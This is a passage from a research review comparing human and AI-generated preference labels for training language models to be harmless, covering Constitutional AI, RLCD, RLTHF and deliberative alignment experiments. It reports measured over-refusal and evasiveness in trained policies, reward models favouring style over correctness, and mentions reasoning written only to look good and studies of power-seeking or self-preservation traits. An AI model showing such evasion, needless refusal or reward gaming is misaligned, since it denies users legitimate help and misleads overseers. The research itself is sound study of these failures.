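*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) still uses a model to judge each pair of responses, but instructs it with the safety rules on which the two responses differ most. Anthropic's original method chose a principle at random, so the principle could easily be irrelevant to the pair.

### When raters prefer the answers but find fewer of them satisfactory

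Detailed rules help only if the labeller can apply them correctly. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent found a case where it could not. They trained a bilingual model based on Llama 2 13B, using labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had no policy trained on human preference labels, so the experiment compares two ways of using AI feedback with the starting model.

In the basic version, GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned about each pair of responses and scored both, once in each order. About 20 annotators then evaluated the trained policy on 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories. They chose between its answer and the starting model's, and separately marked each answer as satisfactory or not.

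| Policy | Preferred to the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62.9% |
| Basic AI feedback | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Hybrid AI feedback | 56.9% | 65.0% |

Basic AI feedback raised the answers' win rate but lowered the share of satisfactory answers by 4.58 percentage points. Both can happen because an answer can win by being more detailed than one that was already satisfactory. For open-ended questions, 95 percent of the answers were satisfactory both before and after training, yet the trained policy's win rate was 85 percent.

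The extra detail sometimes introduced mistakes. When a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave only that line, but the trained policy quoted much more of the poem and explained it inaccurately.

The problem began with GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, which human checks found to be correct for 78 percent of pairs of answers to open-ended questions but only 56 percent for mathematics and 48 percent for multiple-choice questions, no better than chance. The model tended to favour detail and an appealing style over a correct answer. The reward model learned that preference, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. After 360 training steps, the policy's average score on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4.

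"Hybrid" in the paper's title refers to labelling in stages suited to the task, not to a mixture of human and AI labellers. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the labeller first checks each final answer against a known solution and ranks every correct response above every incorrect one. It then compares the reasoning of the correct responses and leaves pairs of incorrect ones unlabelled. This raised label accuracy to 80 percent for mathematics and 82 percent for multiple-choice questions. The average test score after 360 steps stayed at 47.3, and the share of satisfactory answers rose by 2.08 points over the starting model.

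These changes in satisfaction are small. The starting model gave 151 satisfactory answers, the basic version 140 and the hybrid version 156. With 240 prompts, chance alone could easily shift the figure by 4 or 5 points. The decline under basic AI feedback is more convincing than its size suggests, because satisfaction kept falling as training continued and scores on the standard tests fell too. The hybrid method's gain of five answers is not strong evidence that it improved on the starting model.

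### Harmlessness in the Tencent experiment

Harmful requests have no correct answer to check against, so Li and colleagues handled them differently. They sent the starting model 14,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, discarded the obvious refusals and had GPT-4 pick out the harmful responses, which left about 1,000 prompts. A sample check found GPT-4 right about 88 percent of the time. The starting model then rewrote each harmful response as a harmless one, and the two versions formed a training pair.

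On ToxiGen, a test with about 6,500 toxic prompts about minority groups, an automatic classifier marked 1.84 percent of the starting model's responses as toxic. The lowest figure during training was 0.61 percent with basic AI feedback and 0.31 percent with the hybrid method, or roughly 40 and 20 responses. A version with the improved mathematics labels but without the 1,000 harmlessness pairs also got no lower than 0.61 percent, so the pairs probably caused the further reduction. Including them slightly lowered the best average on the four standard tests, from 47.8 to 47.5.

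The human evaluation included only 20 safety prompts. The model gave satisfactory answers to 18 of them (90 percent) before training, 19 (95 percent) after basic AI feedback and all 20 after the hybrid method.

Basic AI feedback therefore seems to have made this model less toxic but its answers less reliable, and the training would have looked successful if judged only by a harmlessness score.

### Sending the difficult pairs to people

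A developer could pay people to label only the kinds of pair that a model labels badly. Lee and colleagues gained nothing from combining human and AI labels for summaries, but they did not direct the human labels to the pairs where the model was weak. It is hard to find the model's mistakes without already having the human labels.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a Microsoft project, look for labels that contradict the general pattern. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the result. The program then calculates, for each pair, the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o chose minus its score for the other. In an invented example, the gaps for three pairs might be +3, 0 and −3:

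- At +3 the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o, and the program keeps the label.
- At 0 it has no clear view, so a person labels the pair.
- At −3 everything it learned from the other labels points the other way, and the program reverses the label without asking anyone.

A new reward model trains on the corrected data, and the process repeats. The program drops some of the doubtful pairs and includes several copies of each human-labelled pair, so that the far more numerous AI labels do not outweigh the human ones.

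Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. On the dialogue data, reward models trained only on GPT-4o's labels predicted the human choice 74.7 percent of the time. Adding human labels for 6 percent of the pairs raised this to 89.6 percent. In a separate run without human labels, five rounds of the same procedure left accuracy at about 75 percent, so the improvement depended on the human labels.

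The 89.6 percent is surprisingly high, since Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained entirely on human labels from the same dataset, reached only 72 to 76 percent. The newer models may have been stronger, but such a large gap suggests that the test pairs were also easier or had cleaner labels.

The team then trained policies by direct preference optimisation on four versions of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model.

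| Labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For summaries, AI and human labels did almost equally well, as they had at Google. For dialogue, human labels were better by 6.5 points, and training on GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement over the starting model. The dialogue result weighs against Google's findings, but the figure does not separate harmlessness from helpfulness, so it does not show which of the two the AI labels failed to improve.

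The selected human labels did even better than a full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noisy pairs, which remained in the all-human policy's training data. A fairer baseline would have cleaned the full set of human labels in the same way.

The method finds mistakes that conflict with the labeller's other judgments, so it can miss consistent ones, which is a bigger problem for safety than for style. If GPT-4o always preferred confident medical advice without warnings, those bad labels would not conflict with its other judgments and would look like the most reliable in the dataset. People check fewer than 0.1 percent of the pairs that look most reliable, which is enough to reveal a general misunderstanding of the task but probably not a consistent error on one subject.

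Another approach is to identify people whose preferences the AI labels represent badly. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B predict the choices of people described in short profiles, and used three larger models to estimate where its predictions were wrong. They then replaced its predictions with correct labels for 20 percent of the comparisons, giving priority to a designated group and to people whose preferences it predicted poorly. This closed 75 to 86 percent of the performance gap between policies trained only on AI labels and those trained only on correct labels.

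In these training runs, however, the "human" labels were synthetic, and Ding and colleagues measured how well a policy predicted preferences, not whether it caused harm. Their method also relies on other models to find the errors, so it would miss any that all the models share.

### Direct comparisons since 2023

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained the same policy on human and on AI safety labels and reported harmlessness separately. In their April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still cite Lee and colleagues on how closely AI feedback can approach human feedback. The Microsoft experiment is the nearest later equivalent, but it reports harmlessness only as part of a general score.

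*Paved with True Intents* (2026) isolates the effect of safety labels, but in a classifier that detects harmful prompts. Replacing the dataset's existing labels with new human annotations, and changing nothing else, raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding human descriptions of the user's intent raised it to 0.822. The researchers had chosen prompts that a strong classifier got wrong, and their annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). Careful human labelling still helped a little on these borderline cases, but a classifier's score does not measure how a policy trained on the same labels would behave.

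The table lists the training comparisons in which researchers changed the source or method of the labels.

| Experiment | Labeller | Policy | Baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | OpenAI model with detailed rules | OpenAI model of about GPT-4's size | Trained human labellers | Responses with no unsafe content; harmless requests answered | 97.3% against 100%; 97.0% against 84.7% |
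| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, labelling in stages | Model based on Llama 2 13B | Basic AI feedback; no human-label baseline | Lowest share of toxic responses; satisfactory answers | 0.31% against 0.61%; 65.0% against 58.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned dialogue model | Human labels from the dataset | Win rate over the starting model, helpfulness and harmlessness together | 49.2% against 55.7% |
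| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o, with people labelling 6% of pairs | Fine-tuned dialogue model | Human labels from the dataset | Same win rate | 58.1% against 55.7% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, with correct labels for 20% of pairs | Qwen3-4B | Correct but synthetic labels throughout | Prediction of preferences | 75–86% of the gap recovered |
| *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision* | Llama 3.3 70B with eight fixed rules | One model trained on each set of labels | Llama 3.3 70B as a judge; no human-label baseline | Toxic requests refused; harmless requests refused | 85.0% against 84.8%; 40.5% against 45.6% |

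## Which conditions the result depends on

Training on AI labels made a policy much safer in Google's experiment but did not improve Microsoft's dialogue policy. The experiments differed in too many ways to show why AI feedback worked in only one of them. Other researchers have varied one or two factors at a time, such as the principles, the form of the labels or the size of the models. Most of these tests compare versions of AI feedback with each other, so they help explain when it works but not whether human labels would have been better. Several also did not measure the harmlessness of a trained policy.

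### How many principles?

Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used to criticise and revise responses, then scored the revised responses for harmlessness with a reward model. Using more principles did not raise the scores. They still used sixteen because they expected a longer list to produce more varied responses, and so more kinds of behaviour to choose from during reinforcement learning, but they did not measure the variety.

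This is fairly weak evidence that the number of principles doesn't matter. Many of the sixteen principles were similar, so a longer list gave the model few new instructions. The reward model was trained on human labels that probably favoured evasion, so it might not have given higher scores even if a longer list produced better explanations. The scores were also for rewritten responses, not for policies trained with lists of different lengths.

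*C3AI* (2025) also suggests that a short list of principles can be enough. It used a statistical method from psychology to select the 15 most informative principles from an initial 58. It judges a constitution by whether the fine-tuned model follows the principles, which is different from measuring whether the model is harmless.

The label an AI gives can depend on the wording of a single principle, as an example from Zhang's experiment with Llama 3-8B shows. A user asked which bank robbers were most effective. One response claimed that answering would take an immense amount of research, and the other said that bank robbery is a serious crime that nobody should celebrate. Under the principle drawn for this pair, GPT-4o had to compare the responses for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias. Neither response contains any of these, so the principle gave no reason to prefer either. GPT-4o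 still chose the false excuse, so its label rewarded evasion. Zhang discarded the pairs for which GPT-4o expressed no preference, about 3 percent of the total, but this pair was not one of them.

### One broad principle or several specific ones

Anthropic's 2023 follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether the single principle of doing what is best for humanity could replace a list of specific principles. The test used nine versions of this single principle and drew one at random for each comparison. One version was the question of which response is less risky for humanity in the long run.

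The labeller applied them to 97,706 pairs of responses to questions about potentially dangerous AI traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The questions did not target ordinary harms such as insults or criminal advice. Anthropic then trained three 175-billion-parameter policies, and crowdworkers compared them in conversation.

| Policy | AI labels | Human labels for helpfulness | Harmlessness Elo | Helpfulness Elo |
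|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97,706, using the sixteen principles of 2022 | 97,706 | Reference | Reference |
| Broad principle with helpfulness | 97,706, using the broad principle | 97,706 | Nearly as high | As high |
| Broad principle only | 97,706, using the broad principle | None | As high halfway through training, then lower | Fell throughout |

The broad principle worked against ordinary harm almost as well as the specific principles did, even though none of its labels dealt with ordinary harm directly. Only the policy trained without human helpfulness labels became less helpful. It also became evasive, which lowered its harmlessness Elo because the raters again had instructions to penalise evasion.

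The order was different on the 0–4 scale from Anthropic's red-teaming project. Both policies trained with the broad principle scored as less harmful than the standard one, and the evasive policy scored as the least harmful. Like Bai and colleagues in 2022, the paper attributes the disagreement to how each measure scores evasion.

The policies differed in their labels as well as their principles. The standard policy's labels were for attempts to provoke ordinary harm, and Anthropic clamped them to between 40 and 60 percent. The labels for the broad principle with helpfulness were hard, meaning either 0 or 100 percent.

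A cleaner test in the same paper compared two reward models. The labeller judged the same pairs twice, once with principles written for five specific traits and once with the broad principle. The reward model trained with the specific principles was slightly better at detecting such traits. The one trained with the broad principle was right only about 60 percent of the time when an AI insisted on its own identity, where guessing would score 50 percent, but it did better on 500 pairs about ordinary harm. Specific principles seem to help most with the harms they name, while a broad principle carries over better to other harms.

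Those 500 pairs also allow a comparison with human feedback, since Anthropic kept only pairs on which four crowdworkers agreed. A reward model trained with the broad principle on a wider range of questions matched the crowdworkers' choices more often than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This favours AI labels, but the two reward models were trained on different questions and responses, and unanimous pairs are presumably the easy ones. In Google's results, the more accurate reward model also did not always produce the safer policy.

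How well the broad principle worked for subtler traits depended on model size. Reward models with 52 billion parameters or fewer trained on the same labels detected ordinary harm rather well, but detected most of the dangerous traits poorly. Performance improved sharply at 175 billion parameters.

### A constitution drawn from public opinion

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared a constitution based on public opinion with the one Anthropic used for its Claude models. About a thousand American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Moderators removed duplicates and unusable proposals, which left 275.

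The researchers then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and ranked the statements by the product of the two groups' rates of agreement. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. Multiplying prevents a large group from outvoting a smaller one, because a statement that either group rejects scores close to zero.

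About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The researchers trained one model with each constitution, using Anthropic's 2022 method. They kept everything else the same, including the human helpfulness labels, the harmful prompts and the random seeds.

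Raters found almost no difference in helpfulness, with Elo scores of 6 for the public model and 8 for the standard one. On harmlessness, the public model scored 0 and the standard model 22. The results table labels this row "Harmfulness", which would make the public model safer, but the text describes the numbers as harmlessness scores, so the standard model probably did slightly better. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

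Huang and colleagues describe the difference as barely statistically significant, and even that may overstate the evidence. With 500 independent comparisons for each pair of models, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 25 points.

The public constitution had a clearer effect on social bias. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a particularly large improvement for disability, which may reflect the principle about accessibility. A model that often declines to guess would also do well on this test, and the public model did decline political questions more often. Still, the result shows that changing the constitution can reduce one kind of harm while an overall harmlessness score stays level or falls slightly.

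The standard model also evaded some questions that the public model answered. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model refused to answer, while the public model explained the evidence that it was real. When asked whether murder should be legal, the standard model declined to make suggestions, while the public model said it could not recommend legalising murder. These examples show that training with a constitution doesn't reliably prevent evasiveness, even when Anthropic's own principles discourage it. They don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues chose the prompts to bring out differences.

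### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked better than hard ones, but they give no figures for the advantage, so the size of any effect on harmlessness is unknown. They suspect the reason is that the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a response a 70 percent chance of being better, it was right about 70 percent of the time.

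Hard labels discard the labeller's confidence, and this can lose more information with a model than with people. Suppose crowdworkers compare a short refusal with a longer one in 100 similar pairs and prefer the longer one in 70 of them. A reward model trained on these labels learns a moderate preference for longer refusals. If a language model instead gives the longer refusal a probability of 0.7 in every pair, all 100 hard labels favour it, and the reward model learns that longer refusals are always better.

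Labels that follow step-by-step reasoning have a similar problem, since nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. One remedy is to sample several chains of reasoning for each pair, so that a response favoured by four out of five gets a label of 0.8. This multiplies the computation needed for labelling. Bai and colleagues instead clamped the labels, which takes less computation. Clamping them to between 0.2 and 0.8 improved the results slightly, and a range of 0.4 to 0.6 improved them further. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

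The earlier formulas for the score gap and the odds of the preferred response show why. The table uses a drift penalty of β = 0.5.

| Label for the preferred response | Score gap | Multiplier for its odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, not clamped | 3.89 | about 2,400 |
| 0.80, clamped to 20–80% | 1.39 | 16 |
| 0.60, clamped to 40–60% | 0.41 | 2.25 |

If the labeller consistently prefers the slightly more emphatic of two refusals, unclamped labels make the emphatic version almost certain, and the policy becomes harsh. Clamped labels push the policy in the same direction, but much less strongly.

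Clamping probably also affected the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, because one reward model learned both. If people choose the more helpful response 75 percent of the time, the reward gap between the two responses is 1.10. An unclamped harmlessness label would easily outweigh that gap, but one clamped to 0.60 would not. If so, the best limit depends on the consistency of the helpfulness labels and the strength of the drift penalty, and 40 to 60 percent is unlikely to be the best range in every case.

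Whether labels are soft or hard matters much less if they are wrong. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model label pairs of responses for harmlessness. Its soft labels were so close to 50 percent that the reward model learned only weak preferences. Hard labels did not help, as a rival method beat the hard-label policy on harmlessness in 85.3 percent of comparisons and the soft-label policy in 84.8 percent.

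### Making the two responses more different

The rival method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), was Yang and colleagues' own and doesn't need a labeller. In ordinary RLAIF, a model answers the same prompt twice, and the two answers are often equally harmful. In one example from the paper, a user wants to spread an insulting claim about someone. One RLAIF response suggests posting it on social media, and the other suggests wording it more generally. The 7-billion-parameter labeller gave the second response a probability of 0.577, although the two are similarly harmful.

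RLCD has the model answer each prompt twice, once with a short description such as "harmless, helpful response" added to the prompt and once with a description such as "harmful, unhelpful response". It then automatically marks the first answer as better. In one example, the first answer called the user's idea bad and warned about the consequences for the victim's life, while the second told the user to go ahead. Yang and colleagues wrote sixteen pairs of descriptions to match Anthropic's sixteen principles.

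The researchers used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with training data from a model of either 7 or 30 billion parameters. People rated 200 pairs of responses for harmlessness on a scale where the two scores add up to 9, and GPT-4 judged 1,000 pairs. The researchers also repeated the GPT-4 comparison with worked examples in the RLAIF labelling prompt, as Anthropic had done.

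| Model that supplied the training data | Human score, RLCD against RLAIF | GPT-4 preferred RLCD | GPT-4 preferred RLCD when RLAIF used worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 5.62 against 3.38 | 84.8% | 80.2% |
| 30 billion parameters | 4.71 against 4.29 | 60.3% | 42.1% |

RLCD was clearly more harmless with the smaller model. With the larger one, its lead among human raters was small enough to be due to chance, and RLAIF with worked examples overtook it. But those examples dealt only with harmlessness, and the resulting policy often gave a stock reply that it was not sure how to help and would like to ask some questions. It gave this reply both to someone who wanted to break into a storage shed and to someone who had only mentioned a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta. GPT-4 judged RLCD more helpful in 56.9 percent of comparisons with this policy.

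Yang and colleagues also tested whether RLCD's advantage came from its contrasting pairs or its labels. They kept the pairs but had the model label them as in ordinary RLAIF. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated the policy trained on RLCD's automatic labels more harmless in 86.0 percent of comparisons, so the contrasting pairs helped little when the model could not judge them. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it did so in only 54.6 percent.

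On harmlessness, reward models trained on the small labeller's labels agreed with human choices on only 35.6 percent of Anthropic's pairs, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. With the 30-billion-parameter labeller, agreement was 45.7 percent without worked examples and 57.0 percent with them.

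A weakness of RLCD is that it does not check whether the model followed the description. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the supposedly better answer may not be better, and has the model score both answers as well. RLCD policies also learned shortcuts. When the descriptions mentioned politeness, the policy soon began most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many of these mentions. The policy often gave irrelevant answers when the descriptions covered only harmlessness.

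Labels may also be more useful when the responses differ more. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, reward models learned to detect dangerous traits better when trained on responses from a 6.4-billion-parameter model than on those from a 175-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the smaller model's responses were more varied. The experiment measured only how well the reward models detected these traits, not how harmless a policy trained with them would be.

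### Which model needs to be strong?

In Constitutional AI, weakness in the model that criticises and rewrites responses has different effects from weakness in the labeller.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the criticisms were necessary by having models rewrite their responses without them. Criticising first gave small models noticeably higher harmlessness scores, but made hardly any difference for large ones. The paper doesn't explain why, but small models may need a written description of the fault to correct it, while large ones may not. As in the test of principles, a reward model trained on human labels scored the rewrites, and the researchers did not compare policies trained with and without criticisms. They kept the criticisms because these may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

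*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* suggests that self-criticism can also fail in small models. The study used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and disabled their refusals by removing a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. The models answered 90 harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote their answers. The study measured the share of harmful answers before and after the rewriting, but didn't train the models or measure whether the rewrites were still helpful.

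The two models based on Llama improved the most. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B often failed to identify harmful answers, and some of their criticisms included suggestions for improving those answers. Llama 3.1 8B usually identified the harm, but often added a warning instead of removing it.

Qwen may have failed as a critic partly because of the form of the question. With its refusals disabled, it nearly always answered "no" when asked whether some behaviour was wrong, and it scored 53.7 percent on a test of everyday morality, little better than guessing. But it scored 82.1 percent on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities. Labelling a pair of responses is also a multiple-choice task, so a model that criticises badly could still be a reasonable labeller. Disabling the refusals had lowered Qwen's score on the morality test from 73.7 to 53.7 percent, so the original model might also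 have been a better critic.

Zhang used a weak model, Llama 3-8B, to rewrite responses and a stronger one, GPT-4o, to label pairs. The trained model became more harmless, but some of its responses still suffered from flaws in Llama's rewrites. A good labeller evidently doesn't make up for poor examples in the earlier stage, at least with only 5,000 labelled pairs. Zhang proposes having a stronger model clean up the rewrites before training.

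A strong labeller does not guarantee an improvement. GPT-4o labelled the response pairs for both Zhang's policy, which became more harmless, and Microsoft's dialogue policy, which did not improve overall. Microsoft's pairs came from Anthropic's existing dataset, while Zhang's came from the model in training. Using the model's own responses may have helped Zhang's policy, although the experiments also differed in their measures and starting models.

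### Would imitation work as well as labels?

A strong model that can label responses can also write them, so the model being trained could imitate those responses instead of learning from the labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this alternative in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Many open models first learned from responses written by GPT-3.5, then from labels by the stronger GPT-4. The improvement in the second stage could come from the labels themselves or simply from using a stronger model than in the first stage.

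The researchers trained several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on the same set of user requests. In the AI feedback setup, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's responses to 10 percent of the requests, then learned from GPT-4's labels for the rest. This usually raised its win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But models that imitated GPT-4's responses to all the requests did as well or better, without any labels. Once a model had imitated GPT-4, adding GPT-4's labels improved it little.

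Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback helps substantially only if the starting model is capable and the labeller is clearly stronger than the model that wrote the example responses. They measured how well the models followed 805 ordinary instructions, and the labeller also acted as the judge. They did not measure harmlessness, and a model that follows instructions well can be more harmful when the instructions are harmful.

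Evidence on harmlessness is mixed. In one version of Anthropic's 2022 experiment, the helpful-only model wrote the revised responses that the policy imitated and also labelled the pairs of responses. The labeller was no stronger than the writer, yet training on its labels made the policy considerably more harmless. In OpenAI's experiment, training with the rule-based reward also made responses safer than training to imitate ideal responses did. A policy that only imitates good responses is never trained on a bad one marked as worse, which may matter more for avoiding harm than for writing a good answer.

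Yang and colleagues got results closer to Sharma's. They trained another policy to imitate only the answers that RLCD had marked as better. When the 7-billion-parameter model supplied the data, human raters found this policy about as harmless as the RLCD policy, with average scores of 4.49 and 4.51. But GPT-4 rated the RLCD policy better in 69.7 percent of comparisons.

The paper compares RLCD with RLAIF, imitation and the untrained model, but it does not compare RLAIF directly with the other two. If GPT-4's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, dividing the odds gives an estimate of the missing results. For example, with data from the 7-billion-parameter model, the odds for RLCD were 5.6 to 1 against RLAIF and 2.3 to 1 against imitation. The estimated odds for imitation against RLAIF are therefore about 2.4 to 1, which means RLAIF would win about 29 percent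 of the time.

| Model that supplied the training data | Estimated harmlessness win rate of RLAIF over the untrained model | Estimated win rate over imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 46% | 29% |
| 30 billion parameters | 71% | 54% |

RLAIF seems to have achieved nothing with the small labeller, where imitation was clearly better, but it did about as well as imitation with the larger one. These estimates are rough and depend on GPT-4 as a judge, but they fit the finding that the small labeller's choices were often wrong. A model that can't reliably recognise the safer of two responses may still be able to write a safe one when asked.

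Zhang's experiment does not show whether the labels were needed. GPT-4o was much stronger than the model that wrote the rewrites, and Sharma and colleagues found that labels can make up for weak examples in this situation. Zhang does not report the attack success rate for the model after imitation alone, and did not try training it on GPT-4o's own responses to the harmful prompts.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback, because people find comparing responses much easier than writing them. Having a language model write a response can often cost less than having it compare two, because it must read both to compare them. A developer deciding whether to replace human labels could therefore also have the strong model write the training responses.

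## What deployed systems show

Anthropic now has Claude write training responses as well as rank them, and OpenAI trains its models to reason about written safety policies. These models are far more capable than the ones in the experiments described so far, but the companies publish much less about how they made them.

### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026). It has more than 35,000 tokens by Willison's count (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026), whereas most of the 2022 principles were a sentence or two each. Much of the extra length explains Anthropic's reasons. Azar (*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026) describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute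 bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

Anthropic calls the constitution a crucial part of training. Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training material:

- texts that help a model learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- responses that fit its values
- rankings of possible responses

The rankings are the kind of AI feedback that Bai and colleagues introduced. The responses are examples for a model to imitate, as the rewritten responses were in 2022. But the original method had no equivalent of the texts about the constitution. The labeller read the principles, and the policy trained only on the results.

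Claude Opus 4.5 evidently learned a long document describing its values. Willison recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got the model to recite the document, which was not in its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the training.

A current Claude model might therefore decline a dangerous request because of the rankings, the example responses or its knowledge of the constitution. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributes, but it acknowledges that Claude's responses may not always live up to the constitution.

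### OpenAI's written policies

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described their method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). In the rule-based rewards that OpenAI had developed earlier, a grader applied the rules and the policy learned only from its scores. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model the text of the rules, in four steps:

1. The program adds the relevant safety policy to a request, for example the policy on self-harm, and a reasoning model thinks it through before answering.
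2. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and the program keeps the good ones.
3. The program removes the policy from the requests and fine-tunes a model on the reasoning and answers that remain. The model now has to recall the policy for itself.
4. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores the model's new answers against the policy. It doesn't see the reasoning, because rewarding that directly could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

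People wrote the policies but didn't have to write the answers or the reasoning. The judge's scores are AI feedback, and they affect both the choice of examples and the reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues evaluated the method by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o and other companies' models. Those models differed from o1 in much more than safety training, so the comparison can't show how well human judges would have done in the same role.

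OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still describes reasoning as valuable partly because it allows models to follow the company's guidelines and policies. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. Because these changes span almost all of training, the judge's contribution could be large or small.

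### Apertus and its Swiss charter

Apertus is a language model that the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers wrote a charter of Swiss values and had a judge model score responses to controversial questions by how well they fitted the charter. They used an existing reward model to score responses to ordinary requests.

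Apertus is useful for comparing AI and human labellers mainly because it is open. Outsiders can download the base model and study how the developers trained it. A team with enough money could collect human judgments on the same kinds of request, under the same charter, and train a second model on them. This experiment would reveal more about disputed political and cultural questions than about requests for dangerous information, because the charter was mainly meant for those questions.

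### What people still do

People still decide most of what the principles say, but they no longer write them alone. Askell and colleagues list "several Claude models" among the constitution's authors and thank external reviewers. The constitution is Anthropic's highest authority on how Claude should behave. Anthropic states on its *Claude's Constitution* web page that all other guidance and training should be consistent with it, so a mistake in the constitution could affect every later stage.

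In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) regard this as the most important human decision in the process. They argue that human preference data contains unstated values, whereas anyone can read a constitution and object to it. They want countries that develop their own models to draft constitutions with the public and revise them regularly. If a disagreement persists after deliberation, the constitution would include both the majority's and the minority's wording. A labeller would then need a rule for choosing between the two, and Beltoft and colleagues leave that rule to those who train and deploy the model.

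People also still supply labels. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of the company's crowdworkers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi found no meaningful change in the training section of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. If that section still includes the passage on crowdworkers, the newest Claude models also learned from both human and AI feedback.

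Red teaming now uses both people and automated attackers. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. The company also uses a model called GPT-Red to write prompts meant to defeat its other models, and it trains on some automated attacks. Google DeepMind also combines automated tests with manual attacks by specialist teams, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

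Outside evaluators provide a further human check, but not necessarily on harmlessness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, among those that tested the model before release. METR (2026) examined how much Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, and it did not help measure how often the model gives harmful responses.

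Models have also started to devise remedies for bad behaviour, as in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026. This work differs from labelling because a labeller judges responses under instructions that someone has already chosen, while a researcher decides what to change, and might well decide that the training needs more human labels. A model could be good at one job and poor at the other. Anthropic is cautious about comparing the automated researchers with human ones, so the study is not evidence that models do this work better than people.

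### Harmful responses and over-refusals

Anthropic reported that its models responded harmlessly to nearly all harmful requests in 2025. The rate was 97.27 percent for Claude Opus 4, 98.76 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and, in November, 99.78 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.13 percent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refused requests were mainly related to chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

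The companies' summaries for 2026 describe most changes relative to other models.

| Model and test | Compared with | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, cybersecurity tasks in a coding tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refused much more reliably | Refused more often |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single requests | Claude Opus 5 | Harmless rate slightly lower, mainly because of illegal substances | Rarely refused |
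| Claude Opus 5.5, security tasks as an agent | Other models in Anthropic's test | Refused least often | Helped with most often, together with dual-use tasks |
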